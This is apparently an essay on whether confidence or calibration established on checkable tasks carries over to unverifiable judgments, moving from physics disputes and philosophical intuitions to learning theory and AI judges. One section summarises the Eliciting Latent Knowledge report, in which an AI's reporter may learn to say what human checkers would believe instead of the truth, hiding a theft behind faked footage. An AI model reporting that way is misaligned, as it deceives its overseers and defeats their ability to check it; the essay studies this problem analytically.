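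Collins thinks the rest of the explanation is social. The physicists he interviewed judged one another's experiments partly by reputation, personality and the size of the university. In *Son of Seven Sexes* (1981), he adds that the negative results were ambivalent until the physicist Richard Garwin published a forthright statement against Weber, after which others did the same. Feiten fairly objects that physicists may gossip about reputations even when they also have good scientific grounds, so the gossip doesn't show that they lacked them.

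### Franklin's reply

Allan Franklin, a physicist who writes on the history and philosophy of experiments, replied in 1994 that there were grounds for rejecting Weber's results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), which he co-wrote, sets out the case. Weber's best answer to the failed calibration was that real waves come in longer pulses than the artificial ones, and that his own analysis was better at finding long pulses. If so, his critics should have found waves by applying his analysis to their own data. They tried this, and also searched for long pulses directly, but found none. They also exchanged data and computer programs to check one another's work. Weber admitted to a programming error that had produced false coincidences between his two bars, and he had reported coincidences between recordings that were in fact made four hours apart.

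Weber had also suggested that a bar might store energy and release it when a wave arrived, which would make it more sensitive than anyone had calculated. Franklin describes how Ronald Drever and colleagues tested this too. For two months they sent in pulses slightly too weak to detect, and stored energy never made one detectable. They also sent in trains of five stronger pulses. If the first pulse had used up stored energy, the later ones should have looked smaller, but they didn't.

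No experiment with artificial pulses can refute the claim that only real gravitational waves release the energy, so a determined defender of Weber could still make it. But the defender would now need separate excuses for the calibration, the reanalysis and Drever's results, and nothing supports any of them except the wish to save Weber's claim. Franklin concludes that physicists made a reasoned judgment, though they had no formal rule for how many failures were enough.

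Both men have made concessions. Collins denies having argued that Weber's critics were irrational or that replication is impossible. He also accepts that the regress is easy to escape when everyone can see whether an instrument works. In another of his cases, physicists found a laser very hard to build but never disagreed about whether a finished one worked, because it could vaporize concrete. Franklin admits, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, that the gravitational-wave case is unlike most of physics, where nobody has reason to doubt the artificial signal. In doubtful cases, he says, physicists work hard to show that the signal is adequate. He also accepts that no combination of checks guarantees a correct result. In a 2016 joint paper, *Two Kinds of Case Study and a New Agreement*, they agree that acceptance of a result always has some social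 component. They now disagree mainly about historical method and what particular physicists intended.

Given the evidence, I expect most readers to side with Franklin about Weber. But his case relies on how physicists tested for gravitational waves themselves, by building more detectors, pointing them at the same sky and comparing the results. Calibration alone would have left Collins's question open. Judgments about poems are also closer to Weber's situation than to the laser's, since a correct verdict on a poem has no visible effect comparable to a laser vaporizing material.

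An older dispute, retold in Boyd's *Epistemology of Experimental Physics* (2021), shows that Collins's worry has some basis. In 1662 Christiaan Huygens built an air pump and noticed that a column of water purged of air bubbles did not fall when he pumped out the air around it. He came to treat this as the mark of a good pump. Robert Boyle suspected instead that Huygens's pump was leaving air behind, and suggested using a gauge. When the physicist Michael Nauenberg repeated the experiments in 2015, he concluded that pumps of that period left at least 15% of normal air pressure, enough to hold the water up. Huygens had mistaken an effect of the pump's weakness for a sign of its quality. Boyd argues that calibration need not be circular, because it uses a signal other than the target and rests on earlier procedures. But those procedures rest on tentative assumptions, which later results can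 overturn.

### A harder signal than the real one

Physicists did better in a 1990s dispute that *Doing Much About Nothing* (Franklin, 2004) describes. In 1985 John Simpson reported a new kind of neutrino, far heavier than any known one. Some radioactive materials give off electrons with a range of energies, and the heavy neutrino would put a small kink in the graph of those energies. Other groups saw no kink, but Simpson argued that their analysis could have hidden it.

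A group at Caltech tried to show that its detector would have detected a heavy neutrino by covering a tenth of the detector with thin aluminum foil. The foil slowed some of the electrons, which should have imitated a heavy neutrino in 1% of decays. A kink appeared, but its size fitted 2.5% and its shape differed from the one a neutrino would make. Franklin thinks it is fair to wonder whether the group would have detected a real 1% effect.

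A group at Argonne National Laboratory mixed a little radioactive carbon into its sulfur source. The group calculated from the distorted graph that carbon accounted for 1.4% of decays, close to the 1.34% it had measured separately. The carbon's distortion was smoother than a heavy neutrino's would be, and therefore harder to detect. The group also measured how the detector responded at the energies where the kink should appear, while earlier experiments had extrapolated from lower energies. It then looked for the heavy neutrino and found no sign of it.

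The artificial signal could differ from the real one as long as the physicists knew how it differed and that the difference made their test more demanding. To know that, they needed an exact description of the kink they were looking for.

### Can anyone calibrate an intuition?

Philosophers also use an instrument to test theories: intuitions, or immediate reactions to particular cases. Suppose Paul Jones's wife Mary hasn't come home. He rings a hospital, hears that a Mary Jones is there, and concludes that his wife is in hospital. The patient is a stranger with the same name, but his wife has had a heart attack and is in another hospital. Most people feel at once that Paul doesn't know his wife is in hospital. Philosophers count this intuition as evidence against the theory that knowledge is justified true belief, since Paul's belief is both justified and true. They test moral theories in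 the same way, on cases like the woman's promise.

Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, argues that this practice lacks a check that science has. When opponents asked whether the mountains on the moon were only flaws in Galileo's telescope, the right response was to point it at things of known size and shape. Cummins thinks no equivalent test is possible for intuitions. As Irikefe (2024) explains in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, Cummins requires test answers that concern the subject of the intuitions. They can't come from intuition or from any other source that itself needs checking, such as the intuitions of experts. They must also go beyond the cases on which everyone already agrees, because a test limited to those cases would be pointless. Only a complete theory of the subject could supply such answers, so philosophers could calibrate intuition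 only once they had a theory that answered their questions without it.

Irikefe objects that eyesight would fail the same test. An eye doctor who checks a patient's vision with a chart relies on her own eyes to see whether the patient read it correctly. If another doctor has checked her eyes, that doctor's eyes need checking too. Galileo's telescope would also fail. He had tried it on towers, but it might have behaved differently when pointed at the sky, a possibility his opponent Martin Horky used against him.

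This shows that Cummins asks too much, but not that we have as much reason to trust intuition as sight. Biologists see the same pattern of dots in cells through light, electron and acoustic microscopes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that such different devices are unlikely to produce the same false pattern by coincidence. Their agreement is evidence that each is reliable, even if nobody has certified any of them first. Sight and touch can check each other in the same way. The philosopher Brian Weatherson finds it hard to see how intuitions could divide into kinds that do this.

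Another philosopher, Avner Baz, adds that someone who misperceives the world soon runs into practical trouble, while someone with an odd intuition only finds that other philosophers disagree. Irikefe answers that people often ignore reality when they have something at stake. In a survey of nearly 700 Americans, 15% of Trump voters said that a photograph of Trump's half-empty inauguration showed a bigger crowd than one of Obama's full one, compared with 3% of non-voters. But everyone else could see from the photographs that this answer was wrong, and there is no similar way to check a judgment about what the woman owes her friend.

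### Extrapolative calibration

Weinberg, Crowley and colleagues (2012), in *Intuition & Calibration*, agree with Cummins that philosophers can't calibrate their intuitions now, but they think it could become possible. Cummins had assumed that a test needs answers across the whole subject. Often an instrument maker needs much less. Weinberg and colleagues name two ingredients:

- A partial certified basis, which is a set of known answers covering part of the subject.
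- A theory of the instrument, which explains how it tracks the subject and why it should go on doing so where the answers are unknown.

Together these justify inferring accuracy across the whole subject, which the paper calls extrapolative calibration. A thermometer maker might check a mercury thermometer at a few known temperatures and trust it between them, because mercury expands steadily as it warms. A good theory of an instrument also shows where it stops being reliable. Mercury freezes at about −39°C, so the thermometer can't be trusted below that temperature.

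Weinberg and colleagues look for a kind of intuition that has both a sound basis of reliable judgments and a theory that extends this reliability to new cases, but they find none. Everyday intuitions, such as that a particular act was cruel, provide a sound basis, but no theory extends their reliability to the unusual cases that philosophers discuss. There are theories that would extend the reliability of clear intuitions, reflective intuitions and expert intuitions, but none of these kinds provides a properly certified basis to start from.

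Irikefe claims to have the missing theory. He argues that people judge philosophical cases with the same abilities they use every day to tell what others know or whether someone is being kind, so the reliability of everyday judgments should extend to those cases. He limits the claim to events that could easily happen in the world as it is. This includes winning a lottery, which is improbable but only requires a few balls to fall differently, and excludes teleportation. He suggests that a chess player can cope with an unfamiliar position because the board and the rules are the same. Even within this limit, he leaves the final decision about whether the judgments are reliable to experiments.

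His best evidence concerns the Jones case. An early study found that people from different cultures disagreed about a similar case, but later studies failed to replicate the finding. When researchers put the hospital story to people in 23 countries and 17 languages, between about 70% and 90% of participants gave the usual answer. This rules out local upbringing as the source of the intuition, but not a mistake that people everywhere make. That possibility matters more for "ought" than for "know", since the way people use a word has a lot to do with what it means, but few people would let a vote settle what the woman should do.

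Irikefe also cites a study by Guy Kahane and colleagues to show that responses to invented cases can be connected with everyday morality. The study found that people who would push a stranger off a bridge to save several others were more lenient about cheating in business. The correlation was 0.25, so one attitude accounted for about 6% of the variation in the other. The responses may well be connected, but a person can bring the same mistaken attitude to both invented and everyday cases.

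### The credentials of moral experts

People face the same problem when they choose whom to ask for advice. A surgeon with an excellent record can tell a patient how likely an operation is to add six months of life, but the record doesn't show that the surgeon can judge whether those months are worth the pain. A logician can confirm that "breaking any promise is unforgivable, so breaking this one is" is a valid argument, but skill in logic isn't enough to judge whether breaking any promise is unforgivable. Psychologists can test whether people who know when they are wrong in one subject also know it in another, but only in subjects where answers can be checked.

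People who need moral advice can't tell whether it is correct, because anyone who could tell wouldn't need it. Philosophers call this the credentials problem. Sarah McGrath, who has written on why people hesitate to defer to moral experts, stresses the lack of independent checks on moral advice. By contrast, anyone can see whether a weather forecaster was right about the rain. Moral experts can still exist despite this problem, but they are hard to identify. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, found that the vast majority believe such experts exist.

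A good reply is that recognizing a solution is often easier than finding one, so a person can need advice and still be able to assess it. The woman may never have thought of asking her friend to release her from the promise, but she may see at once that she should when an adviser suggests it. After twenty such suggestions, she would have reason to listen to that adviser again. Assessing advice this way works when the adviser points out an overlooked option, a missing fact or a contradiction. It works less well when the adviser says that she gives promises too much weight, because she would be using the disputed weight to assess the advice.

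Another reply is that we can partly check people's moral judgment by looking at how they answered questions that were once open. Some people, for example, condemned slavery when most of their neighbors accepted it, and nearly everyone now thinks they were right. But such cases provide only a small basis for checking, and using them means assuming that today's consensus is correct, so they can't reveal errors in that consensus.

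*Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (Cholbi 2018) argues that moral expertise is partly knowledge of the correct or best moral theory, and that experts need this knowledge to advise others. If so, an adviser could offer something like a theory of the instrument, explaining why the same source produces both the judgments people can check and the ones they can't. But people would then have to decide whether the adviser had the right theory, and moral theories are at least as controversial as questions about promises.

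### When extrapolation is reasonable

These disputes suggest four conditions for trusting an instrument beyond the cases on which people have checked it:

1. There are known answers for some cases, obtained without the instrument, and not all of them are easy.
2. There is an explanation of why the instrument works on those cases, and the explanation also applies to the new ones.
3. The known cases resemble the new ones in the respects that the explanation says are important, or are harder.
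4. People have made some checks on the new cases that the instrument could have failed.

A weakness in one ground for trusting an instrument can sometimes be offset by strength in another, and how much support is needed depends on the conclusion. Weinberg (2016), in *Experimental Philosophy, Noisy Intuitions, and Messy Inferences*, argues that the trustworthiness of intuitions depends on which theories they have to support and by what kind of inference. The transfer argument requires only weak discrimination.

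Suppose a judge's confidence has separated right from wrong verdicts on ten thousand proofs, many of them hard. Weinberg and colleagues require a basis that covers part of the subject, and the dispute is over whether proofs and promises belong to the same subject. They do if the subject is "conclusions this judge reaches by reasoning", but not if it is "what people owe each other". Checking more proofs won't settle which description to use (learning theorists have formal versions of this point), so the choice has to rest on the explanation.

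The reason an uncertainty measure works differs from method to method. Members of an ensemble start from different random settings, so they tend to disagree where the training data leave the answer open. This explanation isn't specific to mathematics, so it should also hold for poems. But like the theory of the mercury thermometer, it also implies a limit, because disagreement can't reveal errors that all the members share. Output consistency works for a similar reason, since a judge varies its answers when it is guessing, and it likewise can't reveal errors that the judge repeats in every answer.

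Like everyday intuitions, a probe has a sound basis but no theory behind it, because engineers can train one without knowing what it has learned to detect. If researchers showed that it detects steps in an argument that don't follow, we would have good reason to trust it on arguments about promises, at least for mistakes of that kind.

Engineers can also make artificial signals, for example by inserting a contradiction into the advice about the promise and seeing whether the judge's confidence in that advice falls. This resembles the pulses in Weber's dispute, and it tests sensitivity to contradictions. To match the Argonne experiment, they would need an artificial mistake at least as hard to detect as the real ones. To make one for a judge that undervalues strangers, they would have to know how much strangers' needs should count. They could avoid that question by training a new ensemble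 on labels altered so that strangers count for less than before, then checking whether its members disagree more about cases like the promise. The members probably wouldn't disagree more, since they would all share the error.

The remaining option is to check the new cases directly. Franklin's case against Weber depended on groups with separate detectors, and the dots in cells are convincing because microscopes that work on different principles show them. A second judge from another company could provide a similar check on verdicts about poems if its mistakes came from different sources. Agreement between judges with much the same training would be much weaker evidence, because they could share mistakes, as two light microscopes with the same lens flaw would.

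## What results on checkable tasks leave undetermined

Learning theorists study a general version of the step from judging proofs to judging promises. They have labeled examples from one population, the source, and want to know how well a model will do on another, the target, for which they have examples but no labels. Here the source is a judge's verdicts on proofs, the target is its verdicts on promises or poems, and the label shows whether a verdict was right. Their theorems don't depend on how a particular judge works, so they show how much a track record can establish by itself.

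### Changes in the questions and changes in the answers

Covariate shift changes the mix of questions but not the right answer to each one, so the probability of a label y given a question x stays the same. This happens when an engineer tests a judge mostly on short proofs and then uses it mostly on long ones. Concept shift changes the probability of y given x, so the same question can have a different right answer. This happens when a spam filter trained on one person's mail is used for someone who enjoys the newsletters that the first person marked as spam.

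Moving from proofs to promises is pure covariate shift if x is the full text of the question and the verdict, because the questions are new but the answers to the old ones haven't changed. But for someone who relies on a confidence estimate, x is only a number, such as 95%. If verdicts with that number are right 95 times in 100 for proofs and 60 times in 100 for promises, the relation between x and y has changed, which is concept shift. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) lists missing variables among the common causes of concept shift, and here the missing variable is the subject of the question.

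### Two worlds with the same record

Suppose a judge gives 200 verdicts on proofs and 200 on promises, half of each at 90% confidence and half at 60%. A proof checker determines which verdicts on proofs are correct. The table shows two ways the verdicts on promises could turn out.

| Verdicts | Right in World A | Right in World B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 on proofs, at 90% | 90 | 90 |
| 100 on proofs, at 60% | 60 | 60 |
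| 100 on promises, at 90% | 90 | 60 |
| 100 on promises, at 60% | 60 | 90 |

In World A the judge's confidence about promises is perfectly calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.70. In World B its expected calibration error is 0.30 and its AUROC is 0.30, which is worse than chance. World B could be one in which strangers' needs count for more than the judge allows, and the judge is most confident when it dismisses them. (Many philosophers think that basic moral truths could not have been different. They can read the two worlds as two possibilities that nobody can yet rule out.)

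Any method for deciding whether to trust the judge on promises uses the same proofs, proof labels, promises and confidence numbers in both worlds. It must therefore give the same answer in both, and that answer will be wrong in one of them. Adding more proofs would not help, because those proofs and their labels would also be the same in both worlds.

A good record on checkable tasks is still some evidence that a judge's confidence works elsewhere. Imagine an engineer who starts out thinking there is a 40% chance that the judge's confidence works everywhere, a 20% chance that it works only on checkable tasks and a 40% chance that it works nowhere. Good results on proofs rule out the last possibility, which raises the chance that it works everywhere from 40% to 67%. But the engineer still thinks "everywhere" is twice as likely as "only on checkable tasks", just as before the test. A colleague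 who began with 10%, 50% and 40% would end with only a 17% chance that it works everywhere after seeing the same results. The two engineers differ because they have different views of how the judge works, and the record can't show which view is right.

### What domain adaptation requires

Someone might hope to avoid World B by assuming that the source and the target are related in some modest way. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined three such assumptions:

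- **Covariate shift:** no question changes its answer between the source and the target.
- **Similar inputs:** the unlabeled examples are distributed in nearly the same way in both.
- **A common rule:** some single classifier, from a limited class fixed in advance, makes few errors on both.

Earlier work had shown that similar inputs and a common rule are together enough for learning to transfer. Ben-David and colleagues proved that covariate shift can't replace either condition.

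Their basic example uses points at small, equal steps along a line. The odd-numbered points form the source and are all labeled 0, while the even-numbered points form the target and are all labeled 1. No point belongs to both, so no point changes its label, and covariate shift holds. Because the points alternate, any stretch of the line contains nearly the same share of each population. Each classifier labels everything left of some cutoff 1 and the rest 0. A classifier with its cutoff at the far left is perfect on the source and gets nearly every target point wrong.

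A cleverer method can't avoid this problem, because the even points could equally well all have been labeled 0. Without target labels, a method can't distinguish the two cases. Any answer it gives for a point is wrong in one of them, so its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%. The theorem shows that for every learning method and every sample size, some labeling satisfies the assumptions but gives the method an error of at least 50%, at least half the time.

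The positive result is an inequality, which Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, gives as

target error ≤ source error + A + λ

Two classifiers from the class may disagree at different rates on the source and on the target. A is the largest difference between those two rates for any pair. λ is the smallest total error, source plus target, that a single classifier can achieve.

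Suppose the classifiers predict whether the judge's verdicts are right. If the classifiers read the full text, they can easily tell proofs from promises, so A will be close to 1 and the inequality gives no useful limit, since an error rate can't exceed 1 anyway. If they see only the confidence numbers, A can be 0, as it is in the table, where half the verdicts on each subject are at 90%. Whether the inequality is useful then depends on λ, which nobody can calculate without knowing which verdicts on promises are right. Describing the questions in less detail makes the two subjects look more alike, but it does so by leaving out information that might matter.

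Ben-David also gives a guarantee for cases where covariate shift holds and the source covers the target. If every kind of question is at least C times as common in the source as in the target, the target error is at most the source error divided by C. Suppose geometry makes up 10% of the checked questions and 40% of the new ones, so C is 0.25, and the judge is wrong on 2% of the checked questions. Its error on the new ones is then at most 8%. It reaches 8% if all its mistakes were in geometry, where it would have been wrong 20% of the time. But a set of proofs contains no promises, so C is 0 and the guarantee gives no limit on the error.

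One could bridge small gaps by assuming that similar questions usually have the same answer. Ben-David uses an assumption of this kind to prove a guarantee for a method that gives each target example the label of its nearest neighbor in the source. The guarantee still requires some source examples in every region that contains target examples. The assumption also fits ethics poorly, since adding one sentence ("her friend has already found someone else") can reverse the right answer to a question about a promise.

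### Predicting accuracy without labels

An engineer might need only an estimate of how often the judge is right about promises, not the right answers themselves. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that such an estimate is, in general, no easier to get. Even if we know everything about the source, including its labels, and everything about the target except its labels, we can determine an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if our assumptions also determine how the target labels depend on the questions. Assumptions that show how often an arbitrary judge is right about promises would therefore also show what is right about promises. Cummins reached much the same conclusion about intuitions, that we could calibrate them only with a theory that made them unnecessary.

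No method of estimating accuracy therefore works for every kind of shift. Suppose 50 of 100 checked proofs are valid, and 40 of the valid proofs and 10 of the invalid ones are tidy. In a new batch of 100 unlabeled proofs, 68 are tidy. If tidy and untidy proofs are each as likely to be valid as before (covariate shift), about 61 of the new proofs are valid. If valid and invalid proofs are each as likely to be tidy as before (label shift), 80 are valid. A judge that calls every proof valid is wrong on about 39% of the new batch in the first case and 20% in the second, and we can't tell from the unlabeled proofs which case holds.

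Garg and colleagues nevertheless offer a method that often works. They choose a confidence threshold on labeled data so that the share of examples below it equals the error rate. If a model is wrong on 10% of the labeled examples, the lowest-scoring 10% fall below the threshold. If 25% of new examples fall below the same threshold, the method predicts an error rate of 25%. On image and language datasets with corrupted pictures, new subpopulations and other changes, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

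Real shifts are often much milder than the worst case, so an impossibility theorem should not be treated as a forecast. But the researchers learned that the method worked by comparing its predictions with labels for the new examples. Its success is therefore evidence about shifts between sets of questions that people can check. Treating it as evidence about judgments on promises requires assuming that the shift to those judgments is of the same kind.

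### Calibration within many groups

Another approach is to hold the estimate to a stricter standard on checkable tasks. Suppose a judge gives 80% confidence to each of 100 verdicts, 50 on algebra and 50 on geometry, and gets 48 of the algebra verdicts and 32 of the geometry verdicts right. The judge is calibrated overall, since 80 of the 100 are right. But if geometry later makes up 90% of the questions, only about 67% of the verdicts given with 80% confidence will be right.

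Multicalibration rules this out by requiring calibration within each of many overlapping groups, such as geometry questions, long questions and long geometry questions. With f(x) for the confidence and y equal to 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, the condition is that, at every level of confidence,

average of (y − f(x)) × h(x) = 0

for every function h in some chosen collection. If h is 1 for geometry and 0 for everything else, this is calibration on geometry. If h is 1 everywhere, it is ordinary calibration. The function can also take other values, and then it works as a weight.

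To apply the condition to a new population, let w(x) be how many times as common a question is in the target as in the source. If geometry goes from 50% to 90% of the questions and algebra from 50% to 10%, w is 1.8 for geometry and 0.2 for algebra. Under covariate shift, averaging over the target gives the same result as averaging over the source with each question weighted by w. So if w is one of the functions h, the condition implies that the average gap is zero in the target, and an estimate that is multicalibrated on the source stays calibrated on the target. Wu and colleagues credit this result to a 2022 paper by Kim and colleagues.

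The developer does not need to know the target population in advance. They choose a rich collection of weights, and the guarantee covers every population that one of those weights describes. Kim and colleagues call this universal adaptability, and *Multi-CATE* (2024) describes it as a small bias on any target within a broad class of unknown shifts. According to *HappyMap* (2023), if no weight in the collection fits the target exactly, the estimate of an average in the target will still be about as good as the one from the best weight available. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026), which also assumes covariate shift, proves a more general theorem in which multicalibration itself can carry over to the target.

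Value judgments don't meet the requirement that the source and the target overlap. The source contains only questions with accepted answers, and the target only questions without them. A question like the woman's therefore never occurs in the source, and its weight would be infinite. Reweighting proofs can't supply questions about promises, however many groups the developer includes.

A defender could describe the verdicts more coarsely, by the number of reasoning steps, the number of considerations and how unusual the situation is. Proofs and promises overlap on these features, and a judge could be multicalibrated across them. The guarantee would then apply if, among verdicts with the same features and confidence, those about promises were right as often as those about proofs. That assumption may be plausible for mistakes in reasoning, but it is hard to believe for a mistake about how much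 strangers' needs count, because none of the features measures that weight and no proof depends on it.

Wu and colleagues extend multicalibration to concept shift by letting the functions h depend on the answer as well as the question. The collection of functions must include the ratio between the target and the source for every combination of question and answer, so the developer has to specify in advance how the answers might change. The collection can't include every such function, because some collections are so demanding that no estimate satisfies them. The guarantee is also more modest: no fixed correction of the confidence numbers would improve them much in any of the targets. The paper tests the method on tasks such as estimating poverty, income and electricity use, where labels show how the relation between question and answer changes from place to place. To use the method for promises,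 a developer would need to know how that relation differs from the one for proofs.

### Five models that agree

The disagreement among an ensemble's models can be measured on poems without labels, but it doesn't reflect errors that all the models share. Suppose five reward models score an ornate poem at 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2, giving a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.14. Suppose also that the poem deserves a 1.0 by the right standard, whatever that is, and that the models all score it too high because they learned from raters who overvalued ornament. The mean is then off by 2 points, about 14 times the measured uncertainty.

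The models' average squared error splits exactly into two parts:

average squared error = (error of the mean)² + (standard deviation)² = 4.00 + 0.02 = 4.02

Disagreement between the models measures only the second part, which is 0.5% of the total. Training 500 models instead of five would give a more precise estimate of the 0.02 but would not change the 4.00.

Scoring errors can reverse a comparison when they affect some answers and not others. Adding 2 points to every poem would change no comparison, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences. But suppose the models give the ornate poem an average of 3.0 when it deserves 1.0, and give the plain poem the 2.0 it deserves, with the same spread in both sets of scores. The ensemble then prefers the ornate poem by 1 point, which the formula converts to a 73% probability that it is better. The plain poem should have led by 1 point.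 If *RewardUQ*'s intervals extend two standard deviations on either side of each score, they don't overlap, and the wrong verdict counts as confident.

On a checkable task, the developer would find the 2 points by comparing the scores with the labels, and could then retrain the models. A good record on such tasks shows that the shared errors on them were small, but it does not show how large the shared errors are for poems.

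### When disagreement equals error

Disagreement between models can still be a good guide to how often they are wrong. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks to classify small photographs. In one test, networks trained on the same 10,000 pictures from different random starting settings disagreed on 30.7% of new pictures and were wrong on 33.7%. With separate training pictures, the figures were 34.8% and 33.6%. The first result is surprising because one would expect networks with the same training data to share most of their mistakes, and so to disagree much less often than they err.

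The paper proves that average disagreement equals average error whenever the ensemble is calibrated on the new data, meaning, for example, that an answer chosen by 80% of the networks is right 80% of the time. Suppose 80% of the networks answer "yes" to each of a set of questions and 20% answer "no". Two networks drawn at random disagree with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. If the ensemble is calibrated, "yes" is right for 80% of these questions and "no" is right for the other 20%. A random network is wrong 20% of the time when the right answer is "yes" and 80% of the time when it is "no", so its error rate is also 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

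Now suppose "yes" is right only half the time. The networks still disagree with probability 0.32, but a randomly chosen network is wrong with probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.50.

Jiang and colleagues also varied the kind of picture, using photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. For networks pretrained on a large image collection, disagreement stayed close to error in most combinations of training and test pictures. The exceptions were networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs. A person can see that a sketch of a horse differs more from a photograph than a painting does, but it is harder to rank the differences between proofs, promises and poems.

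The theorem requires calibration on the new data, which can't be checked without labels. Kirsch and Gal (2022) therefore call the approach circular in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, and Jiang and colleagues added a caveat to their own paper after reading a draft of the note. To test whether calibration could be taken for granted, Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on one collection of pictures, then tested them on that collection and on a second one with the same classes but pictures from another source. On both, calibration was worse for examples on which the networks disagreed more, which are the examples where people would most want to know how far to trust the ensemble. Calibration was also worse overall on the second collection.

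But the same experiments also offer some support for the transfer argument. Even as calibration got worse, the actual error rose almost linearly with disagreement. The networks made more mistakes on groups of pictures where they disagreed more, which is the weak discrimination the argument requires. Kirsch and Gal say that the calibration measures don't explain this pattern. Without an explanation, it is hard to know how far the pattern extends. The tests also never changed what counted as right, because the labels came from the same procedure each time.

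### The truth and what checkers would conclude

So far the two worlds have differed in which verdicts are right. Two signals can also match on every checkable task but differ on other tasks. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) use an imaginary vault containing a diamond to describe this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center.

An AI system operates the vault's defenses. It uses a model to predict what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions, and picks actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some actions might let a thief take the diamond but leave the camera showing a fake. To predict that footage correctly, the model must in some way represent the theft. The developers therefore train a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the model's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still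 in the room?" They can train it only on scenarios simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

Two different reporters would get a perfect score in this training. A "direct translator" finds the part of the internal state that represents the diamond and puts it into words. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage. In the simple scenarios people's beliefs are correct, so the two give identical answers. After a theft that the footage doesn't reveal, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is still there. If the people who label the training scenarios make mistakes, the simulator does better in training because it reproduces those mistakes.

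The same distinction applies to confidence. A truth-reporter gives the probability that a verdict is right, and a checker-predictor gives the probability that whoever marks the verdict will mark it right. Wherever the marking is reliable, these probabilities are equal, so calibration, AUROC and every other measure come out the same, and a perfect record on checkable tasks is equally good evidence for both signals. The two can differ in the case of the woman's promise, where the advice might have a 55% chance of being right but a 95% chance of being approved by a panel of raters.

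Proof checkers help somewhat. A proof can persuade every mathematician who reads it and still contain a gap that Lean detects, so training on Lean's results penalizes a signal that only predicts what mathematicians will accept. Christiano and colleagues consider a similar remedy, in which a person plans a trick that will fool an observer and then labels the result truthfully. They find that this rules out one bad reporter but not another, which simulates a better-informed person. Likewise, a signal that only predicts what Lean would accept fits all of Lean's labels. Lean can't assess advice about a promise, so the labels don't determine what such a signal would track there. It might track how orderly the advice looks.

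There are reasons to expect training to favor the truthful signal, and Christiano and colleagues try to turn several of them into training methods:

- **Simplicity:** A human simulator has to contain a model of how people think, while a translator only needs to locate a few concepts. A penalty for complexity should then favor the translator. But the larger and stranger the AI's internal model, the longer the translation, while the model of a person stays the same size.
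- **Speed:** The AI has already worked out what is happening, and a translator can reuse that work, while a simulator has to reason through the scene again as a person would. The penalty fails if the reasoning needed in training is easy. The report considers this more hopeful than the simpler penalties, and leaves open whether a clever choice of training examples could make it work.
- **Consistency:** A simulator might report tampering in one scenario and deny it in an almost identical one where the evidence happens to be off camera. Comparing answers across scenarios could expose it, unless it also learns to keep its stories consistent.

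A later proposal would reward reporters whose answers vary more. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample, a reporter that uses the AI's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among stories a person would find believable.

These counterexamples don't show that failure is likely. The report seeks a method that works even in the worst case, so it rejects any method that fails in one plausible case. It doesn't predict that ordinary training will produce a simulator, and it says that honesty on easy questions would, at first sight, plausibly extend to hard ones. The simplicity argument has some force for confidence estimates, because one general sign of faulty reasoning, used on every subject, is simpler than a separate model of each kind of checker.

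The argument is weaker for language models than for the vault because language models learn by predicting what people write, so they probably already contain a good model of what people would say. If a small probe can extract that model from the network, it doesn't have to build its own human simulator.

Values raise a further problem, which the report avoids by limiting itself to questions with unambiguous answers. The vault's model predicts camera footage, and the footage depends on whether the diamond is there, so the model has to represent whether it is. It is much less clear that anything a language model predicts depends on how much a stranger's need really counts, rather than on how much people think it counts. If nothing does, the network may contain no representation of the correct answer for a truth-reporter to find. An honest confidence signal could still be low in that case, but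 training on proofs gives the model no practice at recognizing such cases.

Researchers can at least test which signal training tends to produce. They could train a confidence estimate on beginners' marks for easy proofs, which the beginners get right, and then try it on harder proofs that regularly fool beginners, using Lean to check which proofs are correct. The estimate would be following the truth if its confidence fell on the harder proofs, or following the beginners' judgment if its confidence stayed high.

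## Whether calibration carries over from one checkable subject to another

Researchers can test whether a confidence estimate trained on proofs also works on chemistry or trivia, but not whether it works on value judgments, such as those about promises. They would learn more from a failure than from a success. Suppose an estimate has a good record on mathematics, and an engineer gives equal chances to three possibilities: it works everywhere, it works on all checkable subjects but not on value judgments, or it works only on mathematics. Success on trivia would raise the chance that it works everywhere from 33% to 50%, while failure would reduce that chance to zero.

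Results are usually mixed. Some uncertainty estimates carry over well to another subject, others do worse than chance, and much depends on how the developers trained them.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers usually teach language models to reason by giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a careful answer, and claiming 100% confidence costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model states a confidence q after its answer and receives

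reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The subtracted term is the Brier score for a single answer. A wrong answer at 90% confidence gets −0.81, and a right one gets 0.99. The same mistake at 10% confidence would have cost only 0.01.

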